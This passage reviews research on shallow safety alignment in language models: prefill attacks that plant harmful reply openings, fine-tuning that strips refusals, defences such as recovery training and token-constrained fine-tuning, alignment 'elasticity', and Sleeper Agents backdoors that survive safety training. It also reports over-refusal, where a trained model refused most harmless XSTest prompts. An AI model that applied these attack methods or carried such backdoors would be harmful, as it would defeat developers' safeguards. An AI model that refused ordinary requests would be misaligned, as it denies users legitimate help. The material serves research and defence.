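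Safety training can also change a model's behavior substantially later in the reply, even where the divergence at each token is low. Suppose a base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off a harmful answer at each token, and safety training raises this to 2%. The divergence at each token is only about 0.04, compared with about 1.6 at the first token in the example above, where safety training cut a probability of 0.8 to 0.001. Yet over a hundred tokens, the chance of breaking off rises from about 10% to 87%. The effect on Llama 2 was evidently weaker than this, but even after forty harmful tokens, 43% of its replies did not count as harmful.

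Other measurements also suggest that safety training has some effect on later words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how probable each token of an unsafe reply is before and after training. Between positions 20 and 100, its baseline training lowered the log probability by 3.3 on average. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely. Training in stages of increasing difficulty lowered the log probability by 9.0, so the baseline left a lot of room for improvement.

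Newer models still have the same basic weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that starting a reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same declining pattern in Llama 3, though it compares a Llama 3 assistant with the base model of the later Llama 3.1, so some of the difference may come from the version change. The paper finds that probabilities changed across the whole vocabulary, including words of style and structure, and interprets the pattern as a sign that learning stopped partway.

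But the shape of the curve depends on how developers train the model. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and reports a divergence that stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on harmful requests but stays low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend*, the model assesses a conversation before it writes its decision. Its divergence from the same system before safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. An early peak therefore seems typical of training that teaches models to refuse in their first words. OpenAI says its recent models reason about policy before they answer, so the curve for Llama 2 may be a poor guide to them.

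### Six steps to remove a refusal

Qi and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, each a single adjustment of the model's parameters. Most of the increase came within the first four steps, with the rate at 22.4% after two and 76.4% after four.

Qi and colleagues attribute the speed to the same concentration on early tokens. The chat model assigned very low probabilities to the first tokens of the harmful answers and much higher ones to the later tokens. Fine-tuning makes its largest corrections where a model's predictions are worst, so the first few training steps mostly changed the predictions for the opening tokens. After fine-tuning, the model's predictions differed most from the original model's at the first positions. Qi and colleagues found that refusals largely survived when they limited how far the predictions for the first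 few tokens could change during fine-tuning, which supports this explanation more directly than these per-token measurements do.

### Erosion by harmless data

Harmless training can weaken refusals too, as in Li and Kim's tests, and Qi and colleagues found that nearly all the damage came early in training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on two ordinary tasks, writing database queries and summarising chats. After ten steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the query training and to 22.1% with the summary training. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%.

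Post-training had taught the model to open harmless replies with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the task examples went straight to the answer. The model therefore gave a high probability to the wrong first token, and training on the examples made large corrections at that position. Qi and colleagues suggest that these corrections disturbed the refusal openings as a side effect.

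One of their control experiments fits this idea. When they started with very small adjustments and increased them over the first ten steps, the attack success rate after the database task was 3.3%, compared with 15.4% in a matching run without the gradual start. After the chat summary task, it was 3.8% instead of 23.4%. The gradual start gave no protection against the harmful examples, where the rate still reached 89.4%. Much of the erosion from harmless data in these experiments therefore came from an abrupt start to training, not from what the model had to learn for its new task. Gemma's rate barely changed, from 1.8% before fine-tuning to between 2.0% and 2.9% after each of three harmless tasks.

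Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found mixed results in a larger study of newer models, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. For each task with checkable answers, they selected the version of the model that did best, as a customer probably would. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, classed as harmful.

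| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Arithmetic problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and fell in five. The two largest rises, for Qwen on multiple-choice science, are probably artefacts. Those models had learned to answer with a single letter and did so even for dangerous requests. Llama Guard classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Without those two cases, the largest rise is less than eight points.

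Other choices also affected how safe a model appeared. After training on arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one collection of requests and less safe on another. A second judge, which checked whether the model complied rather than whether the reply was harmful, generally gave higher rates. Harmfulness also tended to rise during the first one or two passes through the data and then fall, so a researcher who stopped early would report a greater loss of safety than one who trained for the full five passes.

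Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers. The early rise resembles the abrupt damage in Llama 2, but Llama 2 did not recover in more than 600 steps. The two studies also differ in their judges, their requests and how much of the model they trained, so the smaller erosion does not prove that developers have made newer models sturdier. It does show that customers can no longer assume harmless data will erode safety and have to measure the effect for each model and task. These experiments used only harmless data, so they don't show that refusals have become harder to remove deliberately.

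### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues argued informally that the early peak occurs because models almost never see an example that starts harmfully and then refuses. Two papers from 2026 try to derive the pattern mathematically.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that lowers the expected harm of a model's own replies while penalising distance from the base model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let hₜ be the harm to expect from the complete reply once the model has written its first t tokens. The change in expected harm as the parameters change is then

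∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ].

Each position contributes a covariance to the training signal, which measures whether the tokens that an adjustment would make more likely also lead to more harm. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young defines the "harm horizon" as the point after which harm no longer depends on the model's choices, and proves that positions beyond it receive no training signal.

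Suppose a reply can start with "Sure", which always leads to a harmful answer (harm 1), or with "I", which always leads to a refusal (harm 0). If "Sure" has probability 0.8 and a single logit sets this probability, the covariance at the first position is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and training makes "Sure" less likely. After "Sure", the next word might be "here" or "thing", but both lead to harm 1, so the covariance at the second position is 0. Once the probability of "Sure" has fallen to 0.01, the covariance at the first position is also about 0.01. Training then changes the model very little, even though the model has never learned to stop a harmful answer that starts with "Sure".

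Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. This claim is stronger than the proof supports for real models. The proof concerns where training applies pressure, which Young acknowledges is not the same as where behaviour changes. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so a correction to the first word can also affect the fiftieth. That may be one reason unsafe words became less likely at positions 20 to 100. The harm horizon is also short only if the opening determines whether the reply is harmful. If a model sometimes switches to refusing halfway through a harmful answer, its later choices still affect the outcome and receive some training signal.

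*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* bases its argument on how predictable the words in a reply are rather than on harm. It calls a base model consistent if, for any small number ε, there is a point in the reply after which the model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Late words in a refusal then add little to the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimizes. A first word with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, whereas a later word with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01. The paper proves that fine-tuning barely changes the late predictions if the parameter updates are small enough and the model behaves smoothly, and it extends the argument to preference training.

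The paper acknowledges that the assumption of near-certainty does not hold in practice. For 256 harmful requests, the probability that Llama base models assigned to the next word of a refusal or a harmful answer rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The proof limits the late changes by a factor of √(2ε). This factor is 0.14 when ε is 0.01 but 1 when ε is 0.5, so the theorem no longer limits the changes. A word with probability 0.5 still adds 0.69 to the loss, and a long refusal contains hundreds of words. The theorem therefore explains why the signal should weaken along the reply but not why it should nearly vanish.

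An experiment in the same paper suggests that the problem extends beyond the first few words. When 25 tokens of harmful text appeared at a random point inside a refusal, a Llama 2 model with ordinary refusal training continued harmfully in 76.6% of cases, compared with 75.3% when they appeared at the very start. Having already begun to refuse gave the model almost no protection. The model lacked a tendency to return to refusing once harmful text was in place, which can matter anywhere in a reply.

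The two accounts are compatible. Young's applies most directly when developers reward or penalise whole replies. The consistency account applies most directly when models imitate sample refusals, which is how the Olmo models acquired most of their safe behaviour. In many replies, the opening determines both how harmful the reply will be and how it will continue, so both accounts predict an early peak. Their predictions would differ for a long harmful story with an unpredictable plot. The story's words stay hard to guess, so the consistency account allows a late training signal, while Young's account predicts no signal once the model has committed to telling the story. Neither paper includes such a test.

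Neither explanation seems to depend on writing left to right. *A2D* (2025) finds that safety training in diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a reply in any order, also has its strongest effect on the choices they make first. Neither proof covers these models, but the idea behind both, that early choices determine most of what follows, may well apply to them.

### Untouched dispositions or untouched predictions?

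Measurements by word position show that, after a harmful opening, a chat model's predictions about later words stay fairly close to the base model's. This finding is narrower than the liability argument, which is about the model's dispositions.

That does reveal a gap in the model's tendency to refuse. A broad disposition to avoid helping with harm should carry over to replies that someone else has begun, even if training didn't cover them, but in Llama 2 it often did not. Still, the result doesn't show that the model had an underlying disposition to do harm. The Llama 2 base model answered most harmful requests when it had to start the reply itself, yet when given the first few words of a refusal, it completed the refusal almost as dependably as a chat model. Safety training seems instead to have left in place a readiness to continue whatever text has begun, whether that is a refusal or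 a harmful answer. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that a base model can portray many characters.

A model's word predictions also may not show what it represents internally. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply and read the model's activations there. Using those activations, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy. The classifier still detected most harmful replies after fine-tuning had stopped the model from refusing. It flagged over 99% of them after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Gemma 2 on ordinary instructions, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

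A model can have information without being disposed to act on it. A base model may well represent the difference between a recipe for soup and one for poison without any tendency to withhold the poison, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can find a distinction that the model never acts on. But Zhang and colleagues also tested the models' behaviour by letting them continue writing after the inserted marker. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Gemma 2 refused 0.4% of the requests in one collection without the marker and 90.8% with it, with no further training.

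Gemma 2 still had a strong tendency to refuse, but it depended on being at the start of a turn. This counts against the idea that safety training had changed only a few words, since the model took the harmful text before the marker into account. It also confirms the practical weakness, because an attacker who controls how a reply begins can keep the model from reaching the point where it would refuse. Measurements that start from someone else's harmful text cannot show whether the same model would avoid harm in unfamiliar situations where it writes every word itself.

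## Training models to recover after a bad start

Training data almost never contain a reply that starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses, so Qi and colleagues made some, which they call safety recovery examples. A Llama 2 chat model continued harmful answers about half the time before training on 256 of these examples, and almost never afterward. It is less clear whether this gave the model a broader tendency to avoid harm.

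### Refusing in mid-sentence

Each example joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. If the request were for a forged payslip, the reply might run "Open a spreadsheet and enter the I cannot fulfil your request." Training minimises

0.2 × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ],

where E is an average over examples. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable after the harmful opening. The harmful words serve only as context, so the model gets no training in writing them. The second term does the same for harmless requests x′ and their replies y′, and its purpose is to keep the model useful.

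Qi and colleagues took the harmful answers from a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained not to refuse, and the refusals from the original chat model. They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, with replies written by the original chat model, so the second term rewards the model for answering as it did before. Ten passes through the 256 examples took 160 training steps.

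The table shows attack success rates on the same 330 harmful requests before and after this training. For the last three rows, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each model further before testing it.

| Test | Original Llama 2 chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
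| Many sampling settings, worst reply counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on chat summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

The model lost little usefulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers, so safety training now had more effect there.

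An experiment in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* suggests that the improvement came from the harmful openings rather than from extra safety training in general. The paper trained Llama 2 further on either ordinary refusals or the same refusals preceded by 50 tokens of harmful text. Attacks that started the response with 25 harmful tokens succeeded 75.3% of the time after training on ordinary refusals and 3.8% of the time after training with harmful openings.

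The fine-tuning results have no such control. Half of the recovery examples were ordinary refusals, so the better resistance to harmless fine-tuning may come from extra practice at refusing rather than from greater token depth. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning still worked more than half the time. Qi and colleagues had to start from a finished assistant because Meta had not released its alignment data. They expect recovery examples would work better if used throughout post-training.

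### Guarding the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, which accepts that refusals depend on the opening words and protects those words during later fine-tuning. For each token yₜ in the new training data, let

Δₜ = log P_original(yₜ) − log P(yₜ),

where both probabilities depend on the request and the preceding tokens. Δₜ is zero at the start and becomes negative as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. The method replaces the usual loss with

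Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ)).

This multiplies each token's ordinary training signal by 2/(1 + exp(−βₜΔₜ)). The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability rises above its original value, faster when βₜ is larger. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, about 2% of the signal remains when βₜ is 2, and 89% remains when βₜ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

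Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 4.6% with these limits and 88.9% without them. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The model could still learn most of a harmless task, reaching 37.4% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues applied the strong limit to every token, attack success was 0.5%, but arithmetic accuracy fell to 2.1%. With the weak limit on every token, attack success was 86.2%. The gradual start to training also helped, as attack success under the chosen limits was 29.1% without it.

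This method preserves a shallow safeguard without deepening it. Fine-tuning can still change the model almost freely after the fifth token. The tests also let the model write its own opening, so they don't show what it would do after a harmful one. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose the method, but someone with a copy of the weights could use the ordinary loss instead. Adding the limits to the recovery-trained model brought no consistent gain. Attack success after harmful fine-tuning was 5.2%, so greater token depth contributed little once the opening was protected.

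### Did safety training stop too early?

Other researchers have tried to increase token depth without recovery examples. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* argues that safety training changes the model in the right direction throughout a reply, but that the training signal weakens at later positions, so learning there is incomplete. As an indicator of incomplete learning, it counts "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the assistant does.

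This count is weak evidence. Probabilities sum to 1, so whenever two models differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model. If perfect safety training raised the probability of "I" from 0.2 to 0.9, the combined probability of all other tokens would fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and most of them would probably be more likely under the base model. A second experiment in the paper supports the account better. At every step of a reply, the researchers exaggerated the difference between the Llama 3.1 assistant and its base model by lowering the probability of tokens that were more likely under the base model. Attack success after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The assistant's later predictions evidently already leaned towards refusal, but too weakly to change the outcome.

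The paper's method, targeted completion, trains this exaggeration into the model. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose score for each token is 1.2 times the assistant's score minus 0.2 times the base model's. A token that scores 2 in the assistant and 4 in the base model scores 1.6 in the teacher, so it becomes less likely. The method also penalises the 100 tokens that the base model scores highest.

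With harmful openings in place, attack success fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama 2, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1, and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3. For Qwen2.5 it fell only from 85.9% to 44.3%. The paper also tested recovery examples on Llama 2, and they did about as well, at 0.8%. Another test used targeted completion to repair a model that harmless fine-tuning had made less safe. Attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 69% to 73% for three other methods. The rate had been 47.4% before the fine-tuning, so the repair returned the model to about its original level of safety, which was already poor.

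### From easy examples to hard ones

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* instead changes the order and pace of preference training. It starts from versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 without their built-in refusals. For each request in the training data, the model first writes its own reply, and the researchers compute

m = similarity(own reply, safe reply) − similarity(own reply, unsafe reply).

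An example with a high m is easy, because the model already answers much as it should. Training goes through three groups of examples in order of increasing difficulty, with the harder examples in each group added gradually. Preference training normally discourages a model from moving far from a fixed reference copy. Here the current model becomes the new reference after each group, so it can move further in total.

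This staged training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 nearly three times as strongly as ordinary preference training (9.0 versus 3.3). Yet attacks that supplied a harmful opening still succeeded on 29.1% of requests for Llama 3 (down from 41.6%), 23.5% for Qwen3 (down from 60.0%) and 15.3% for Yi (down from 34.2%). One likely reason is that the suppression figure covers only the exact wording of particular unsafe replies, and a model can give the same help in other words.

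The new reference copies explain only part of the improvement. An older method also renews the reference but shuffles the examples within each group, and it left attack success at 36.9%, 43.0% and 24.9%. All of these methods trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on two kinds of matrix, so a small update was enough to produce considerable token depth.

The paper also has some of the best evidence that deeper training generalises. For kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, the rate of harmful replies fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. For the common kinds, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three quarters, although the paper stresses that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare kinds. The training therefore worked well beyond its most frequent examples. However, the models had been through safety training before their refusals were removed, so the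 new training may have revived some of what they had learned earlier.

Other safety work does not reliably teach models to recover from a bad start. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method designed to defend against attacks made through the prompt. When attackers instead supplied a harmful opening for the model's reply, the method cut their average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate for Llama 3 8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5%, and the paper concludes that some models may need explicit training on such openings. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that all 50 open-weight models it tested, from six providers, could be led into harmful replies by these openings.

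### Using a judgement the model already makes

Recovery training may not need to teach a model to recognise harm. When the marker that opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through a reply, it already brings out the model's own judgement of harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues used this effect to build two defences that don't change the model's parameters.

In the first defence, the system pauses at regular intervals, inserts the marker into a copy of the reply and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The second defence applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the marker, without generating extra tokens. It caught nearly all harmful replies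 in every open model tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The first defence worked less well on DeepSeek models, but the classifier still detected their harmful replies, so their activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones even when the models didn't refuse.

After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma 2 with recovery training refused 58.1% of the requests in one collection, while the ordinary model with the inserted marker refused about 91%. Much of the ability to refuse late in a reply was therefore present before recovery training, which perhaps explains how 256 examples could have such a large effect.

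These checks protect only models that run on someone else's servers, because a person who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off. Some harmful text may also reach the user before the system stops the reply, as can happen when a model refuses halfway through. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) belongs to a line of work that teaches models to delete a chosen number of preceding tokens and continue from there, so that they can correct a reply as well as abandon it.

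### A deeper disposition or a second habit?

A disposition should show in situations that the training did not cover. By that standard, recovering after a bad start looks more like a second habit, although it applies in more situations than the first.

Qi and colleagues' training examples put the harmful text at the very start and use at most 100 tokens of it. Changing either condition weakens the protection. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attack success against the recovery-trained model rose from 3.8% to 18.4% when the 25 harmful tokens appeared inside a refusal instead of at the start. The rate after ordinary refusal training was 76.6%, so recovery training still helped when the harmful text came later. Training on harmful text inside refusals lowered the rate on this test to 2.7%, and the model did almost as well when the text came first, at 6.5%. But when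 the harmful text at the start was 100 tokens long, twice the length used in training, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time against both this model and the original recovery-trained one.

Zhang and colleagues found similar limits. Across four collections of harmful requests, the recovery-trained Gemma 2 refused between 47% and 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, while the ordinary model almost never refused. The training gave no protection against one method that automatically rewrites harmful requests. Attacks using that method succeeded 92% of the time before the training and 94% after it.

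Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. They separate starting a reply safely from recovering after an unsafe start, and define the recovery probability as the chance that a model eventually refuses after a given opening. Training on fixed replies evaluates the model's predictions only at points along those replies. If an opening leads to points that training doesn't cover, two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from that opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that predictions at different points can vary independently. In a real model they share parameters, which is presumably why recovery carried over in part to harmful text inside a refusal. The result therefore shows that training on fixed replies doesn't guarantee recovery elsewhere, though recovery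 may still occur.

The paper also tests whether a model has learned to refuse in general or only to produce one phrase, by comparing how probable various refusals are before and after training. In a Qwen2.5 model that other researchers had trained to give fixed refusals to disguised harmful requests, the model's most common refusal had become more likely and all other kinds much less likely. A single wording made up 99.7% of its replies to harmful requests. After eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text. That model was not trained on recovery examples, so the result does not apply directly to Qi and colleagues' model. But their refusals came from a chat model that opened almost every refusal in one of two ways, so their model would be worth testing in the same way.

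Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method trains the model on replies it writes itself. The model answers a disguised harmful request, while a frozen copy is given the plain request and assigns probabilities to each next token of the same reply. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, including at points where a harmful answer is already under way. They prove that the two models' recovery probabilities differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between their complete continuations. If K is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.1. But K adds up over the tokens, so an average divergence of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives K = 2 and a limit of 1. The bound is then uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

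The method worked fairly well. All kinds of refusal became more likely, and the model recovered more often than the one trained with fixed refusals at every length of harmful opening tested. But it also refused far too many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, the original Qwen2.5 complied with 84% and the newly trained model with 31%. The new model called ending a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it. Refusal had become more general, but the model seemed to respond to words such as "kill" as much as to actual harm. Deeper safety training does not have to cause this much over-refusal, which stayed near zero on XSTest with the staged curriculum.

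Further fine-tuning may also weaken recovery faster than ordinary refusal. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma 2 on Alpaca, and after only 50 steps its refusal rate when a response began with 100 harmful tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama 2 withstood harmless fine-tuning well, but they tested it on plain requests with no harmful opening. The two studies also used different models and data, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who checked only plain requests after fine-tuning could miss the loss of recovery.

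Newer work applies the idea to models that reason before they answer, and tries to teach them to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as well as to recover. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), some replies during reinforcement learning begin with flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning is unsafe when the request is harmful and needlessly cautious when the request is harmless. The model earns a high reward only if it overrides the flawed reasoning, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. The paper reports that the benefit carries over to ordinary requests without a flawed start, which is closer to what a disposition would require. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such openings in half of its training data. But it generates the flawed reasoning for its tests the same way,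 so a good score on them would not show that the model can recover from other kinds of mistakes.

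## Which trained behaviours survive further training

Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 could lose its ability to recover from a bad start within fifty steps of harmless fine-tuning. Two papers from 2024 suggest opposite conclusions about how typical such losses are. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that language models are elastic, and that further training tends to return a fine-tuned model towards its pretraining. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and ordinary safety training did not remove it.

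### Why compression might favour pretraining

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Training that improves a model's predictions therefore reduces the number of bits needed to store its training data. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor whose limited capacity is shared by several datasets, and ask which dataset's compression worsens most when the model is trained on another.

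Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised measures of how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means that the two sides are proportional, up to a constant factor. As later data arrives, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

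Suppose the pretraining data is a thousand times the size of the alignment data, and the constant is 1. If further training lengthens the code for pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, it lengthens the code for alignment data by one bit per token. An extra bit halves a token's probability, so a twenty-token refusal becomes about a million times less likely, while a pretraining passage of the same length becomes only about 1% less likely.

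Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. The size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to the stretch:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ.

The theorem supports this picture less strongly than it appears to, because the constant in the proof is 1/α² rather than 1. Here α describes the shape of the probability distribution that the paper assumes for its data, and the proof assumes that α is large. If α is 10, a thousandfold difference in data produces only a tenfold difference in the rate of change. Ji and colleagues name the assumed distribution as the main limitation of their theory.

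The direction of the change is also in doubt. In the theorem, both normalised rates rise as later data arrives. The paper defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so by that definition a rise means better compression, but the paper describes it as worse. The theorem as written compares the sizes of two changes and does not establish that the model loses its alignment.

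A further assumption is that the model compresses all three datasets together, each in proportion to its size. Real training happens in stages, and the latest data counts for far more than its share of the total. Suppose refusals follow harmful requests 1% of the time in the pretraining data and 99% of the time in the alignment data, and there is a thousand times as much pretraining data. A model that pooled the two would refuse only 1.1% of the time, so safety training would hardly have worked. With pooling, a hundred harmful examples could not remove a model's refusals either. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on experiments.

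### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' replies, and later versions on earlier versions' replies. Training loss was lower in the second case in all 27 comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.202 when the first version was trained on the second's replies and 0.159 when the second was trained on the first's. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later version had also had more training, which might by itself make it better at predicting replies of this kind, without any pull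 towards pretraining.

In the rebound experiment, Gemma and Llama 2 models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern.

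Rebound seemed to grow with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same happened with versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, up to 3 trillion tokens. If this holds for the largest models, safety training will become harder to preserve as developers scale up. But a larger model may also learn faster from whatever data comes next, including unsafe replies. When the later data teaches the opposite of the earlier data, a return to pretrained behaviour and faster learning would both reduce safety, so the fall alone can't distinguish them.

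Ji and colleagues also reversed the order for film reviews, training models on negative ones first. The models rebounded from those too, so elasticity, if that is the right explanation, is not specific to good behaviour.

### What the pull depends on

Further training on data unrelated to safety is a cleaner test of whether trained behaviours survive. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly. They chose the examples either at random, by largest gradient (the ones that would change the model most), or by closeness to the median gradient. They then measured how far each model had moved from its base model and from the original assistant.

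With the largest gradients, Qwen2.5 ended up closer to its base model (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to the original assistant (0.25). With median gradients, the divergences were 0.18 and 0.17. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients and to 5.8% with median ones. Llama 3.1 also moved a little way towards its base model, but even with the largest gradients it stayed closer to the assistant (0.14) than to the base model (0.51).

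The examples with large gradients mostly called for short answers where the assistant would have written a long one. This fits Qi and colleagues' observation that harmless examples can do damage by correcting a model's stock openings. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients point from the assistant back towards the base model. They found modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers, and call the evidence preliminary.

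Their remedy is to train only on examples with median gradients. When Qwen2.5 was trained on four tasks in succession, the average attack success rate was 10.2% with this selection and 36.7% without it. Capping the size of each gradient alone gave 31.2%, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of each step. The selection adds about 51% to the computation.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers an explanation of rebound that doesn't mention pretraining. In its simplest case, the pull on a model's next token is

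−S × Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σ bᵢ²,

where S is the chance that the reply will turn out safe, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each token in safe and in unsafe replies. A negative result means a pull away from safety. Let S be 0.9, and let unsafe replies have ten equally likely openings, so that Σ bᵢ² is 0.1. If every safe reply opens with the same token, the pull is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe replies also have ten equally likely openings, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about a tenth as strong.

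The paper tested the prediction by training Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 base models on safe replies that ranged from a single template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started at the same level of safety but lost it faster, even when the later training data was Alpaca. The paper presents this result as consistent with the theory, not as a direct measurement of the pull. Developers could try training on more varied safe replies, since safety training often teaches a few stock refusals.

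### A planted behaviour that stayed

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether a model could keep an undesirable tendency through safety training. They trained Claude models to behave normally unless a particular string appeared in the prompt. When it did, the models repeated a hostile sentence instead of answering, as a harmless stand-in for more dangerous behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

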